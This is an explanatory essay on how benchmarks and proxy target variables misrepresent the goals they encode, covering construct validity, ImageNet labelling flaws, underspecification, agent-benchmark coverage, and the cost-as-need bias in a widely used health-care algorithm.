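# How benchmark datasets and operationalised targets misrepresent the goals they are meant to encode

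## What a benchmark is and how a goal becomes a score

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare computer systems. It consists of a set of examples with recorded answers, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them or exam questions with an answer key, and a rule that turns a system's responses into a score. The people who build benchmarks usually want systems that can recognise objects, understand language or pick out the patients who need help, rather than systems that only do well on those particular examples. The benchmark stands in for that goal because engineers can only train and grade a computer on data.

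Turning a goal into data requires people to choose what to count, which cases to collect, whom to ask for the right answers, and how heavily to penalise a given mistake. Social scientists use the term operationalisation for choosing something recordable to stand for something that is not. A proxy is any measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. It can leave out part of the goal or include something unrelated to it. A system may then score well and still disappoint the people who wanted it, even though the score was calculated correctly.

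### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the vocabulary comes from supervised learning, the usual method for building a program that predicts something from data. Suppose the program has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat. Nobody knows how to write a rule for this in terms of pixels. Hardt and Recht (2021) note in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that describing mathematically which images are likely to be cat pictures looks no easier than spotting the cat. But people can collect photographs and write "cat" or "no cat" beside each one. Each photograph together with its answer is called an example, and the answer is called its label.

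The program contains a function $f$ with adjustable settings, which takes an input $x$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$. A loss function compares the prediction with the label $y$ and returns a penalty, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training means adjusting $f$ until the average penalty over the $n$ collected examples is as small as possible. That average is the empirical risk:

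$$R_S[f] = \frac{loss(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + loss(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The builder really wants to minimise the risk, $R[f] = \mathbb{E}[loss(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average penalty over the whole population of cases. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole population. Hardt and Recht call the empirical risk a proxy for the risk, and the builder adopts this proxy before anyone has asked whether "cat" was the right thing to predict. The difference between the two, $R[f] - R_S[f]$, is the generalisation gap. A program that has merely memorised its photographs has an empirical risk of zero, so the gap equals its entire risk, and it may be useless on a new photograph.

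To see the gap, builders train a model on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its average penalty on the other part, the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify using the test average as an estimate of the risk. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The test examples must be drawn independently from one distribution, meaning one fixed mix of cases (statisticians call such examples "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). And there must be enough examples for the average to be stable. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, if researchers have tuned their models to earlier results on the same test set, the estimate may still be valid but needs more data.

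Textbook supervised learning assumes that the training examples also come from that same distribution, and anyone who deploys a system because of its test result assumes the same of the cases it will handle in use. This assumption is hard to satisfy. To draw an i.i.d. sample of American voters, a pollster would repeatedly pick names at random from the complete roll, but no such roll exists for the sentences people speak in English. Hardt and Recht raise this difficulty and then set it aside, as learning theory commonly does. Large language models also depart from the textbook form. They learn mostly from general text, and many are tested on a benchmark without being trained on it, so the training and test data no longer come from the same source.

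When the conditions hold, the result is strong, but it covers only how well the system will agree with labels of this kind on cases of this kind. The mathematics can't show whether the labels record the right thing, because $Y$ in the formula is whatever somebody wrote down.

### Benchmarks and the Common Task Framework

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define tasks, metrics and benchmarks, which people often confuse. A task is a particular specification of a problem, as represented by a dataset (philosophers would call the dataset an extensional description of the task, and a description in words an intensional one). A metric summarises a system's performance over one or more tasks in a single number. A benchmark is a combination of data and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a common framework for comparing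 methods, and that they treat as representing some task or ability. A dataset that only one laboratory uses is therefore not yet a benchmark.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also count a public leaderboard as part of a benchmark. Their example is MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers consider the benchmark too easy and essentially solved.

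The word "benchmark" was used in computing before AI researchers adopted it. In the 1960s, computer buyers ran the same benchmark program on several machines to decide which to purchase. AI researchers came to benchmarks because of trouble with their funders. The engineer John Pierce had accused people in the field of being deceived by the glamour of would-be theories when they should have looked at performance. From the mid-1970s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, stayed out of speech research for about ten years. Its staff had no good way to tell whether the funding had produced any progress. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by making evaluation central to the programme. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, doubt that any other sort of programme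 could have been funded at the time, at least in America.

The arrangement that Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM promoted became known as the Common Task Framework. The organisers publish labelled training data, and each competitor tries to infer from them a rule for predicting the labels. A referee then scores the rules on data that the competitors have not seen. This addressed Pierce's complaint, because a charming demonstration could not improve a score, and it let a sponsor follow progress from one round to the next. It also sped up research. Raji and colleagues recount from Church's history that researchers who once had new results twice a year could now evaluate their experiments every hour. The method has changed little since. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces a benchmark to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part and ranking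 the models on the rest.

The early tasks were modest. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) describes speech recognisers that transcribed read commands and spontaneous queries about air travel, and text systems that filled in database templates from Navy messages and, later, news reports. Wayne wrote that DARPA's machine translation work was only just beginning that year, although accounts of the period often date it to the 1980s. Benchmarks took longer to spread across the whole field. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) placed their rise in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and remembered an earlier period of "patient money", with no deliverables attached. One of them summed up DARPA under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics".

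A sponsor could compare a transcription or translation test with the job it represented and see how well they matched. This became harder as benchmarks were built for broader goals. The ImageNet paper presented its very large collection of labelled photographs, released in 2009, as the most comprehensive coverage of the image world, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". The GLUE and SuperGLUE papers offered their bundles of English language tests as frameworks for research towards general-purpose language understanding. Researchers then read rising scores as progress in vision or understanding in general. Raji and colleagues do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, but they argue that the Common Task Framework worked for tightly scoped practical tasks, and that "understanding" apart from any setting is not a task of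 that kind.

Benchmark scores now matter a great deal in both research and regulation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work by Koch and Peterson, who argue that when prestigious publication requires the best accuracy, scientists are safest refining proven methods rather than trying new ones. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

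### From goal to score, and back

The conversion from a goal to a number runs through a chain of links:

goal → construct → target variable → examples → labels → metric → score

An imaginary newspaper can show what happens at each. It lets readers comment under its articles, and the editors want software to filter out the vile comments.

Their *goal* is for readers to be able to argue without being harassed into leaving. This is already a choice, since the advertising department would prefer a page with no unpleasantness at all and the lawyers worry mainly about libel. A goal is whatever the people who commission or use a system want from it, stated or not, and they may want different things.

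The editors then decide to look for "toxicity". Toxicity is a *construct*, a quality that nobody can observe directly, like health need or reasoning ability. By choosing it, they treat the problem as one of individual comments. But fifty mildly sarcastic replies to one person may drive her away just as surely, even if none of them is toxic.

The *target variable* is the quantity that the model learns to predict. Here $Y^*$ denotes the outcome people care about, which is whether a comment drives somebody out of the discussion, and $Y$ denotes the recorded stand-in. The newspaper could use past deletions by its moderators or complaints from readers, but it decides to ask hired raters whether each comment would make a person want to leave, and takes the majority view of three. The software therefore learns to predict what raters think about leaving, without any record of whether people actually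 left.

The engineers take 20,000 comments from last year's archive as *examples*. The archive leaves out everything the moderators deleted, so the worst abuse is missing, and each comment comes without the conversation above it. The *labels* depend on who the raters are and how their instructions treat irony, quotation and swearing between friends. If two raters say yes and one says no, the dataset records only a yes, without the disagreement.

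The *metric* is the share of test comments on which the filter agrees with the label, so a wrongly blocked comment lowers it as much as a missed insult does. The filter's *score* is 97%. If the raters marked 5% of the comments as toxic, a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 95%.

The editors now have to reason from the score back to their goal. They see 97% and conclude that the filter recognises toxic comments, and therefore that their readers will stay. The three statistical conditions support only the first step, from 97% on the test set to about 97% agreement with similar raters on similar comments. The editors need other kinds of evidence to show that the raters' opinions match toxicity and that filtering out toxic comments keeps readers. Comments also won't stay similar for long once writers learn what the filter blocks. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency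 of a measure to become less reliable when people aim at it.

The further a claim goes beyond what a benchmark measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a claim about a criterion, meaning something one can measure directly. They are much weaker evidence that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, because that is a claim about a construct, which one can't measure directly.

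### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what test makers should establish before publishing a test. It found that the existing ideas did not cover tests of personality traits. If a test is meant to predict a definite outcome, one can correlate its scores with that outcome. An employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block score predicts something he does care about. If a test samples a known body of material, one can check the sampling. But no outcome or body of material was accepted by everyone as defining a trait such as anxiety. For such cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure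 of the construct.

They defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It gets its meaning from the network of statements that connect it with other constructs and with things one can observe. In one of their examples, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating needs no further defence, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. No single coefficient settles the question, but together they are consistent with the anxiety interpretation and make the ambition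 interpretation less plausible.

The outside standard, or criterion, used to check a test may be less reliable than the test itself. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers later proved so much more consistent that nobody would now correct one by touch. Cronbach and Meehl therefore held that the validity of the criterion is under investigation along with that of the test. In machine learning, the labels in a dataset are usually the criterion, so they too need evidence that they are valid.

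*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways that educational and psychological tests can miss their construct. The first is construct under-representation, where the test leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure. The newspaper's dataset has this defect if it contains plenty of swearing but hardly any polite contempt. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can lower scores, as when a history test written in difficult prose penalises weak readers who know their history, or raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Capital letters would similarly inflate a filter's score if most of the toxic comments in the test set were typed in them.

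Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment, and he admitted that people will disagree over what counts as irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". The two tests could use identical items and differ only in the construct they are meant to measure.

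For this reason he treated validity as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. Cronbach and Meehl had made a similar point forty years earlier: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The newspaper's 97% may be good evidence that the filter agrees with these raters about last year's comments, weak evidence that it protects readers, and no evidence about how it would perform on a Portuguese gaming forum. Whether the benchmark is valid therefore depends on which conclusion is being drawn from it.

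Borsboom and colleagues, whose work Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, instead treat validity as a property of the instrument, which is valid when the construct causes differences in the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible, because Borsboom and colleagues' view is about what validity is and the other is about how to establish it. For benchmarks they follow the second view. They write the inference as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where the measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with additional assumptions $A$, yield the conclusion $I$. Raji and colleagues hold that no dataset can adequately embody a general ability, but Freiesleben and Zezulka allow that ImageNet scores might support a conclusion about image classification in general, provided that someone states the necessary assumptions, such as that gains on ImageNet carry over to other collections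 of images, and checks them.

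## How a dataset sets the boundaries of a task

The editors of the imaginary newspaper started with a description of what they wanted and ended up with 20,000 labelled comments, and their software learned only from the comments. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) examines this step from description to dataset in language research. Schlangen treats a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which can be described in two ways. An intensional description explains the mapping in words. It is usually informal and relies on terms such as "translation" that the reader already has to understand. An extensional description is a list of inputs paired with their outputs.

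To turn a task's description into pairs of inputs and answers, somebody has to write instructions for the people who will supply the answers. One of Schlangen's examples is entailment, where one sentence follows from another. Hired workers would struggle to follow the instruction "classify entailment relations", so the collector asks them whether a situation that sentence A describes well could normally also be described by sentence B. The word "normally" changes the task. A logician would not accept that a man asleep on a park bench must be tired, but a worker following this instruction probably would.

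Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset from validating it. Verifying it means checking that each pair of input and output is correct according to the task's description in words. Validating it means arguing that the pairs, taken together, are good examples of the task. A collection of giraffe photographs with accurate descriptions would pass verification. But it would be a poor dataset for the task of describing images, though perhaps a good one for describing images of giraffes. Researchers have standard methods for verification, such as measuring how often annotators agree, but validation is less formal. One warning sign is a model that does well without an input the task should require, such as the picture in a test of questions about pictures.

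He also proposes a way to tell whether a model has learned the task or only the dataset. Researchers collect a second dataset for the same task description, with different instructions or from a different source. At the least, the same learning algorithm should succeed when trained on the new data. It is stronger evidence if the model trained on the first dataset does well on the second without retraining.

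### Why a missing case has no weight

Training by empirical risk minimisation chooses the function with the smallest average penalty $R_S[f]$ on the collected examples:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_S[f]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the model could become under different settings. The test score is the same kind of average over the held-out examples. Suppose two functions agree on every giraffe in the training and test sets, but one recognises elephants and the other calls every elephant a giraffe. Neither set contains an elephant, so the two functions have the same training loss and test score, and the builder has no reason in the data to prefer the one that recognises elephants.

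A single missing photograph does no harm if the collection includes others like it, because a sample is supposed to stand for cases outside it. The trouble comes when a whole kind of case is missing. If the collected cases fall into kinds $k$, each with share $p_k$ and its own risk $R_k$, then the overall risk is

$$R[f] = \sum_k p_k R_k[f]$$

When $p_k$ is zero, the model's performance on kind $k$ has no effect on its total accuracy. When $p_k$ is 0.01, failing every case of that kind lowers accuracy by one percentage point, which the builder may recover with a small improvement on a more common kind. Users encounter these kinds in different proportions, and a kind that is rare in the dataset may make up most of the cases one user sees.

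The collected examples still affect how the model handles an elephant, because training on giraffes adjusts the same parameters that will process the elephant. Models often perform well on kinds of input that were not in their data. But the model's answers about elephants don't affect the loss, so they have no influence on training.

### Inputs, answers, context and visible mistakes

Suppose a charity starts building a service that describes photographs to blind people from the giraffe collection. Zoo visitors took the pictures in daylight and deleted the bad ones, so the *inputs* are sharp and well framed. The charity's users will send crooked pictures with a thumb over the lens. Adding elephants would widen the range of animals but wouldn't reduce this difference in picture quality.

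The dataset also fixes the answers. Each photograph comes with one descriptive sentence, so there are no examples in which the right response is to say that the picture is too dark to make out or to ask what the person wants to know. A written description of the task might have allowed both responses.

The dataset also leaves out context, because each photograph comes without the user's reason for sending it. One user may be choosing a postcard and another may want to know whether the gate in front of her is shut, but the dataset has a single correct description for both. More accurate labels would not help, because the input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two requests.

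Finally, the dataset limits which mistakes anyone can see. If the score depends on how many words the model's sentence shares with the recorded description, writing "three giraffes" for "two giraffes" barely lowers the score. A mistake about the gate may not affect the score unless the gate is in the recorded description. The charity could therefore train several models that score equally, only some of which are safe to use near a gate.

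### Models with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different predictors that perform about equally well on data like its training data. Arbitrary details of training, rather than the score, then determine which predictor the builder gets. The paper showed that this happens with real systems.

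Their simplest case is a textbook model of an epidemic. In the first weeks almost everybody can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people $I$ grows approximately as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore reveal the difference $\beta - 1/D$ but neither quantity separately. With $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$, the growth rate is 0.3 a day. It is also 0.3 with $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$. Yet if one works out the peaks, about 3% of the population is infected at the height of the first epidemic and about 58% at the height of the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated such forecasts and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started.

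They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number used to generate arbitrary choices in training such as the initial settings. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million other images, varying the seed and the way they set its initial values. They tested every copy on the ordinary test and on two stress tests, one using artificially damaged ImageNet pictures and the other using ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

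| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Researchers already knew that such classifiers were brittle, so they expected average accuracy to drop. The evidence for underspecification is how much the copies differed from one another. On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on damaged ones. The ObjectNet result is much less dramatic. The copies differed systematically, but by far less than the overall loss of accuracy, so all of them performed poorly.

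The same method revealed differences that matter more in practice. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the ordinary test. Only 287 images came from that camera, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). In another experiment, the team used the language model BERT to build 100 versions of a program that rates how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

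In each example, a suitable stress test exposed the difference. Such a test in effect adds the missing kind of case to the evaluation, so it works only for kinds that somebody has thought of.

### ImageNet's thousand answers

ImageNet's builders had to choose the possible answers before they could collect photographs. They took them from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning that linguists had made for other purposes. Raji and colleagues point out that the resulting classes are uneven, ranging from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". The version researchers normally use as a benchmark has 1,000 classes, including 24 for terriers.

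*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's photographs got their labels. For each class, the builders typed its WordNet synonyms into several search engines, sometimes adding the name of the parent category, so that a search for whippets included "whippet dog". The search term became the proposed label of every picture returned. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then selected from a grid of these pictures all those that contained the object, with instructions to ignore anything else in view. A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it.

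The ImageNet workers only confirmed or rejected one suggested label, without knowing the other 999 possibilities. A person who doesn't know that the list also includes "school bus" has no reason to reject "passenger car". To measure the effect, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and asked new annotators about other plausible labels as well as the official one. When asked the original yes-or-no question about one label at a time, the annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs.

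Next, Tsipras and colleagues showed annotators the plausible labels for each photograph side by side, and asked them to give each object one label and choose the main object. More than a fifth of the photographs (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label. A photograph of a soldier might be labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, although most people would say that it shows a military uniform. Classifiers were about 10% less accurate on the photographs with several objects, but nearly all of this gap disappeared when the name of any object in the picture counted as correct.

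Better vision could not have fixed some of the remaining errors, because ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". On several such pairs, the best classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the whole validation set of 50,000 photographs, which researchers use for testing. Image models proposed labels for each photograph, and where the proposals differed from the official label, five people judged each proposal. The new answer key, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", often accepts several answers for a photograph. The original ImageNet labels scored 90.02% on it. Two classifiers, BiT-L and Noisy Student, scored slightly higher than the original labels used to grade them. BiT-L might have had an advantage because it had helped to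 propose the new labels, but Noisy Student had not helped and scored almost the same.

Beyer and colleagues also compared progress on the two sets of labels. Each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 of a point on ReaL among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the later improvement came from learning which of several correct answers the builders had recorded. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A system that recognised everything and picked one correct name at random would have matched the official label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

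Some of that might come from correctly identifying the main object in a picture. This doesn't fully explain it, because Tsipras and colleagues found that models still matched the official label far more often than chance on photographs where most people had chosen a different main object. The models also made real improvements. When Beyer and colleagues asked people to examine the remaining errors, the better models had made fewer clear mistakes under either set of labels.

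### Can a dataset stand for a general ability?

ReaL corrected many of ImageNet's labels but kept its photographs and its list of classes. Raji and colleagues argue that no such correction could make ImageNet a test of vision in general. The title of their paper comes from a 1974 children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

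The first of the comparison's two criticisms is that every dataset comes from particular places and times. Raji and colleagues cite a study that traced 45% of the photographs in the 2011 version of ImageNet to the United States and about 1% each to China and India. Another study found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for "wedding" and even for "spice".

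Raji and colleagues also object that the contents were chosen for convenience, when a real test of a general ability would need some theory of what the ability consists of. Their second case, GLUE, shows this more clearly than ImageNet. Its creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licensing, file formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The chosen tasks all involve classifying an English sentence or a pair of sentences, and four of them are variations on inference. Raji and colleagues find no systematic treatment of negation, or of pragmatics, which covers what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They also argue that adding more tasks would not make the benchmark a test of general ability.

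A finite sample can represent a larger whole, as a poll can represent an electorate, so the fact that datasets are finite isn't enough to support this argument. But pollsters can sample from a list of voters, and no such list exists for language understanding. GLUE's tasks therefore couldn't be drawn as a fair sample, and nobody can work out what share of the ability they cover. The objection is strongest for abilities whose range no one has specified, and much weaker for a task such as reading handwritten postcodes.

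Benchmarks are useful because their fixed boundaries make comparison possible. Before a US government programme called FERET began in 1993, few developers of face recognition had reported results on a common set of pictures, so there was no sound way to say whose method was better. The ImageNet competition produced a decisive comparison in 2012, when AlexNet, an early deep neural network, beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the competition's best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. A photograph counted as correct if the official label was among a system's five guesses.

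Beyer and colleagues note that techniques which improved ImageNet scores usually worked on other tasks too, such as generating speech and playing Go. When another group rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell, but the improvements from one model to the next carried over.

Schlangen's two tests show the limits of this defence. Image classification passed the weaker test, because researchers could train the same methods on new data and succeed again. The trained models did much worse on the stronger test. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues tested had not been trained on ObjectNet, and they recognised about a quarter of its pictures. A benchmark can therefore help researchers choose which methods to copy without showing much about what a particular trained system can do elsewhere. Microsoft made a claim about a particular system in January 2021, when its language model beat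 the human score on SuperGLUE and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Comparisons between methods become less informative as scores rise. AlexNet's 11-point lead was too large for duplicate classes or arbitrary label choices to explain much of it. By 2020, Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original ImageNet labels, but the gap was only 0.01 points on the reassessed labels (ReaL).

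### Which work benchmarks leave out

Paid work, unlike understanding, has been catalogued. The US government's O\*NET database lists occupations and the tasks and activities they involve. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used it to examine 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act over several steps in an environment such as a web browser. The researchers sampled about 10,000 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each one to fields of work and to skills. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was around 90%.

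Most of the tasks in the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied belonged to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%. Physical labour can't explain these low shares, because the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The tasks mostly tested getting information and working with computers, and very few tested dealing with other people. The researchers attribute this to convenience, since benchmark builders favour tasks that they can state in a few lines and check automatically. They acknowledge that programming ability is useful in many other fields, so the shares somewhat overstate how neglected those fields are. Benchmarks can avoid this pattern. GDPval has only 220 tasks, but it covered more of the skills than any other benchmark in the study, and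 no benchmark covered more fields.

The size of the gap depends on the counting method. Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks and found at least some coverage of 35 (85%) of O\*NET's 41 general work activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead assigned whole benchmarks to activities, and placed 452 public benchmarks under only 24 of the 41. The other 17, all physical or managerial, had no benchmarks.

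Both counts rest on a loose definition of coverage. In the financial-services mapping, 21 benchmarks fall under "Assisting and Caring for Others", and many of them are versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two benchmarks fall under "Developing Objectives and Strategies", and one of them is the bar exam.

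## How a goal is replaced by a target variable

A dataset can contain all the right cases and still record the wrong thing about each. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients may have a database with a row for every patient and columns for diagnoses, test results, appointments and bills, but no column for how much help each patient needs. To train a model, someone has to choose one of the existing columns, or a combination of them, as the target variable.

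Data scientists call the step of turning a goal into a target variable problem formulation. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a lender wants to know which applicants are creditworthy but settles for predicting which will miss a payment. Problem formulation can take months, and the target may change several times along the way.

### How a good sales lead became a credit score above 500

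Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

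Nobody at CarCorp had a settled idea of what made a lead good. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they decided that a lead was good if the dealer could finance it. Dealers had different rules for approving finance, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they couldn't do the matching without knowing this.

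The team turned to credit scores, which matter a lot in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had these only as ranges, for about a tenth of its leads, and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. The business analysts then suggested predicting only whether a person's score was above or below 500, because market research indicated that people above 500 were much more likely to get approval. But many of the records fell in the range 476 to 525, which spans 500. The models did barely better than chance, and the company eventually halted the project.

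By then the team had replaced lead quality with financeability, financeability with dealers' decisions, and dealers' decisions with a credit score above 500. Each replacement made sense given the data they had, but the last one would have affected customers. Matching could have sent a person with a score of 480 to a dealer who had approved people like her before. With a cut-off at 500, dealers might never have seen her name. Matching would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that it is fairer. The staff did not openly debate such questions. When the project failed, one analyst blamed the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead.

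### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

The same kind of substitution affected patient care across the United States. Hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

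In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for selecting patients for extra-care programmes. They obtained its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records. The algorithm used a year of claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

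Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. Cost data was also widely available. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that much health-care data exists because hospitals have to bill insurers, and that nobody collected it for later prediction projects.

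The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

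The reason is that the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that poverty can still make it hard to get to a doctor, and they cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently.

A small example with invented numbers shows why accurate prediction didn't help. Suppose that each person's need is a number $n$, and that care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A but only $700 in group B, because people in group B get less of the care they need. A programme admits everyone whose predicted cost reaches $7,000, and the predictions are perfect. The need at which a person gets in is then

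$$n_A = \frac{7000}{1000} = 7, \qquad n_B = \frac{7000}{700} = 10$$

Someone in group B with a need of 9 would cost $6,300 and be turned away, while someone in group A with a need of 7 would get a place. More data or a better algorithm can't fix this, because the model already predicts cost perfectly. It would also get a perfect score on a test set, since the test labels are costs too. The organisers could lower the threshold for group B to $4,900, but they could only work out that figure with a measure of need other than cost.

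### What changed when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity with a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, so no hospital could have made the same selection in advance.

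They also used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
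|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Overall performance alone might not have shown that the choice of target variable mattered, because all three models did reasonably well at finding both expensive patients and ill ones.

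The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams kept the existing model and changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

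Doctors' judgement had corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled at the hospital, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

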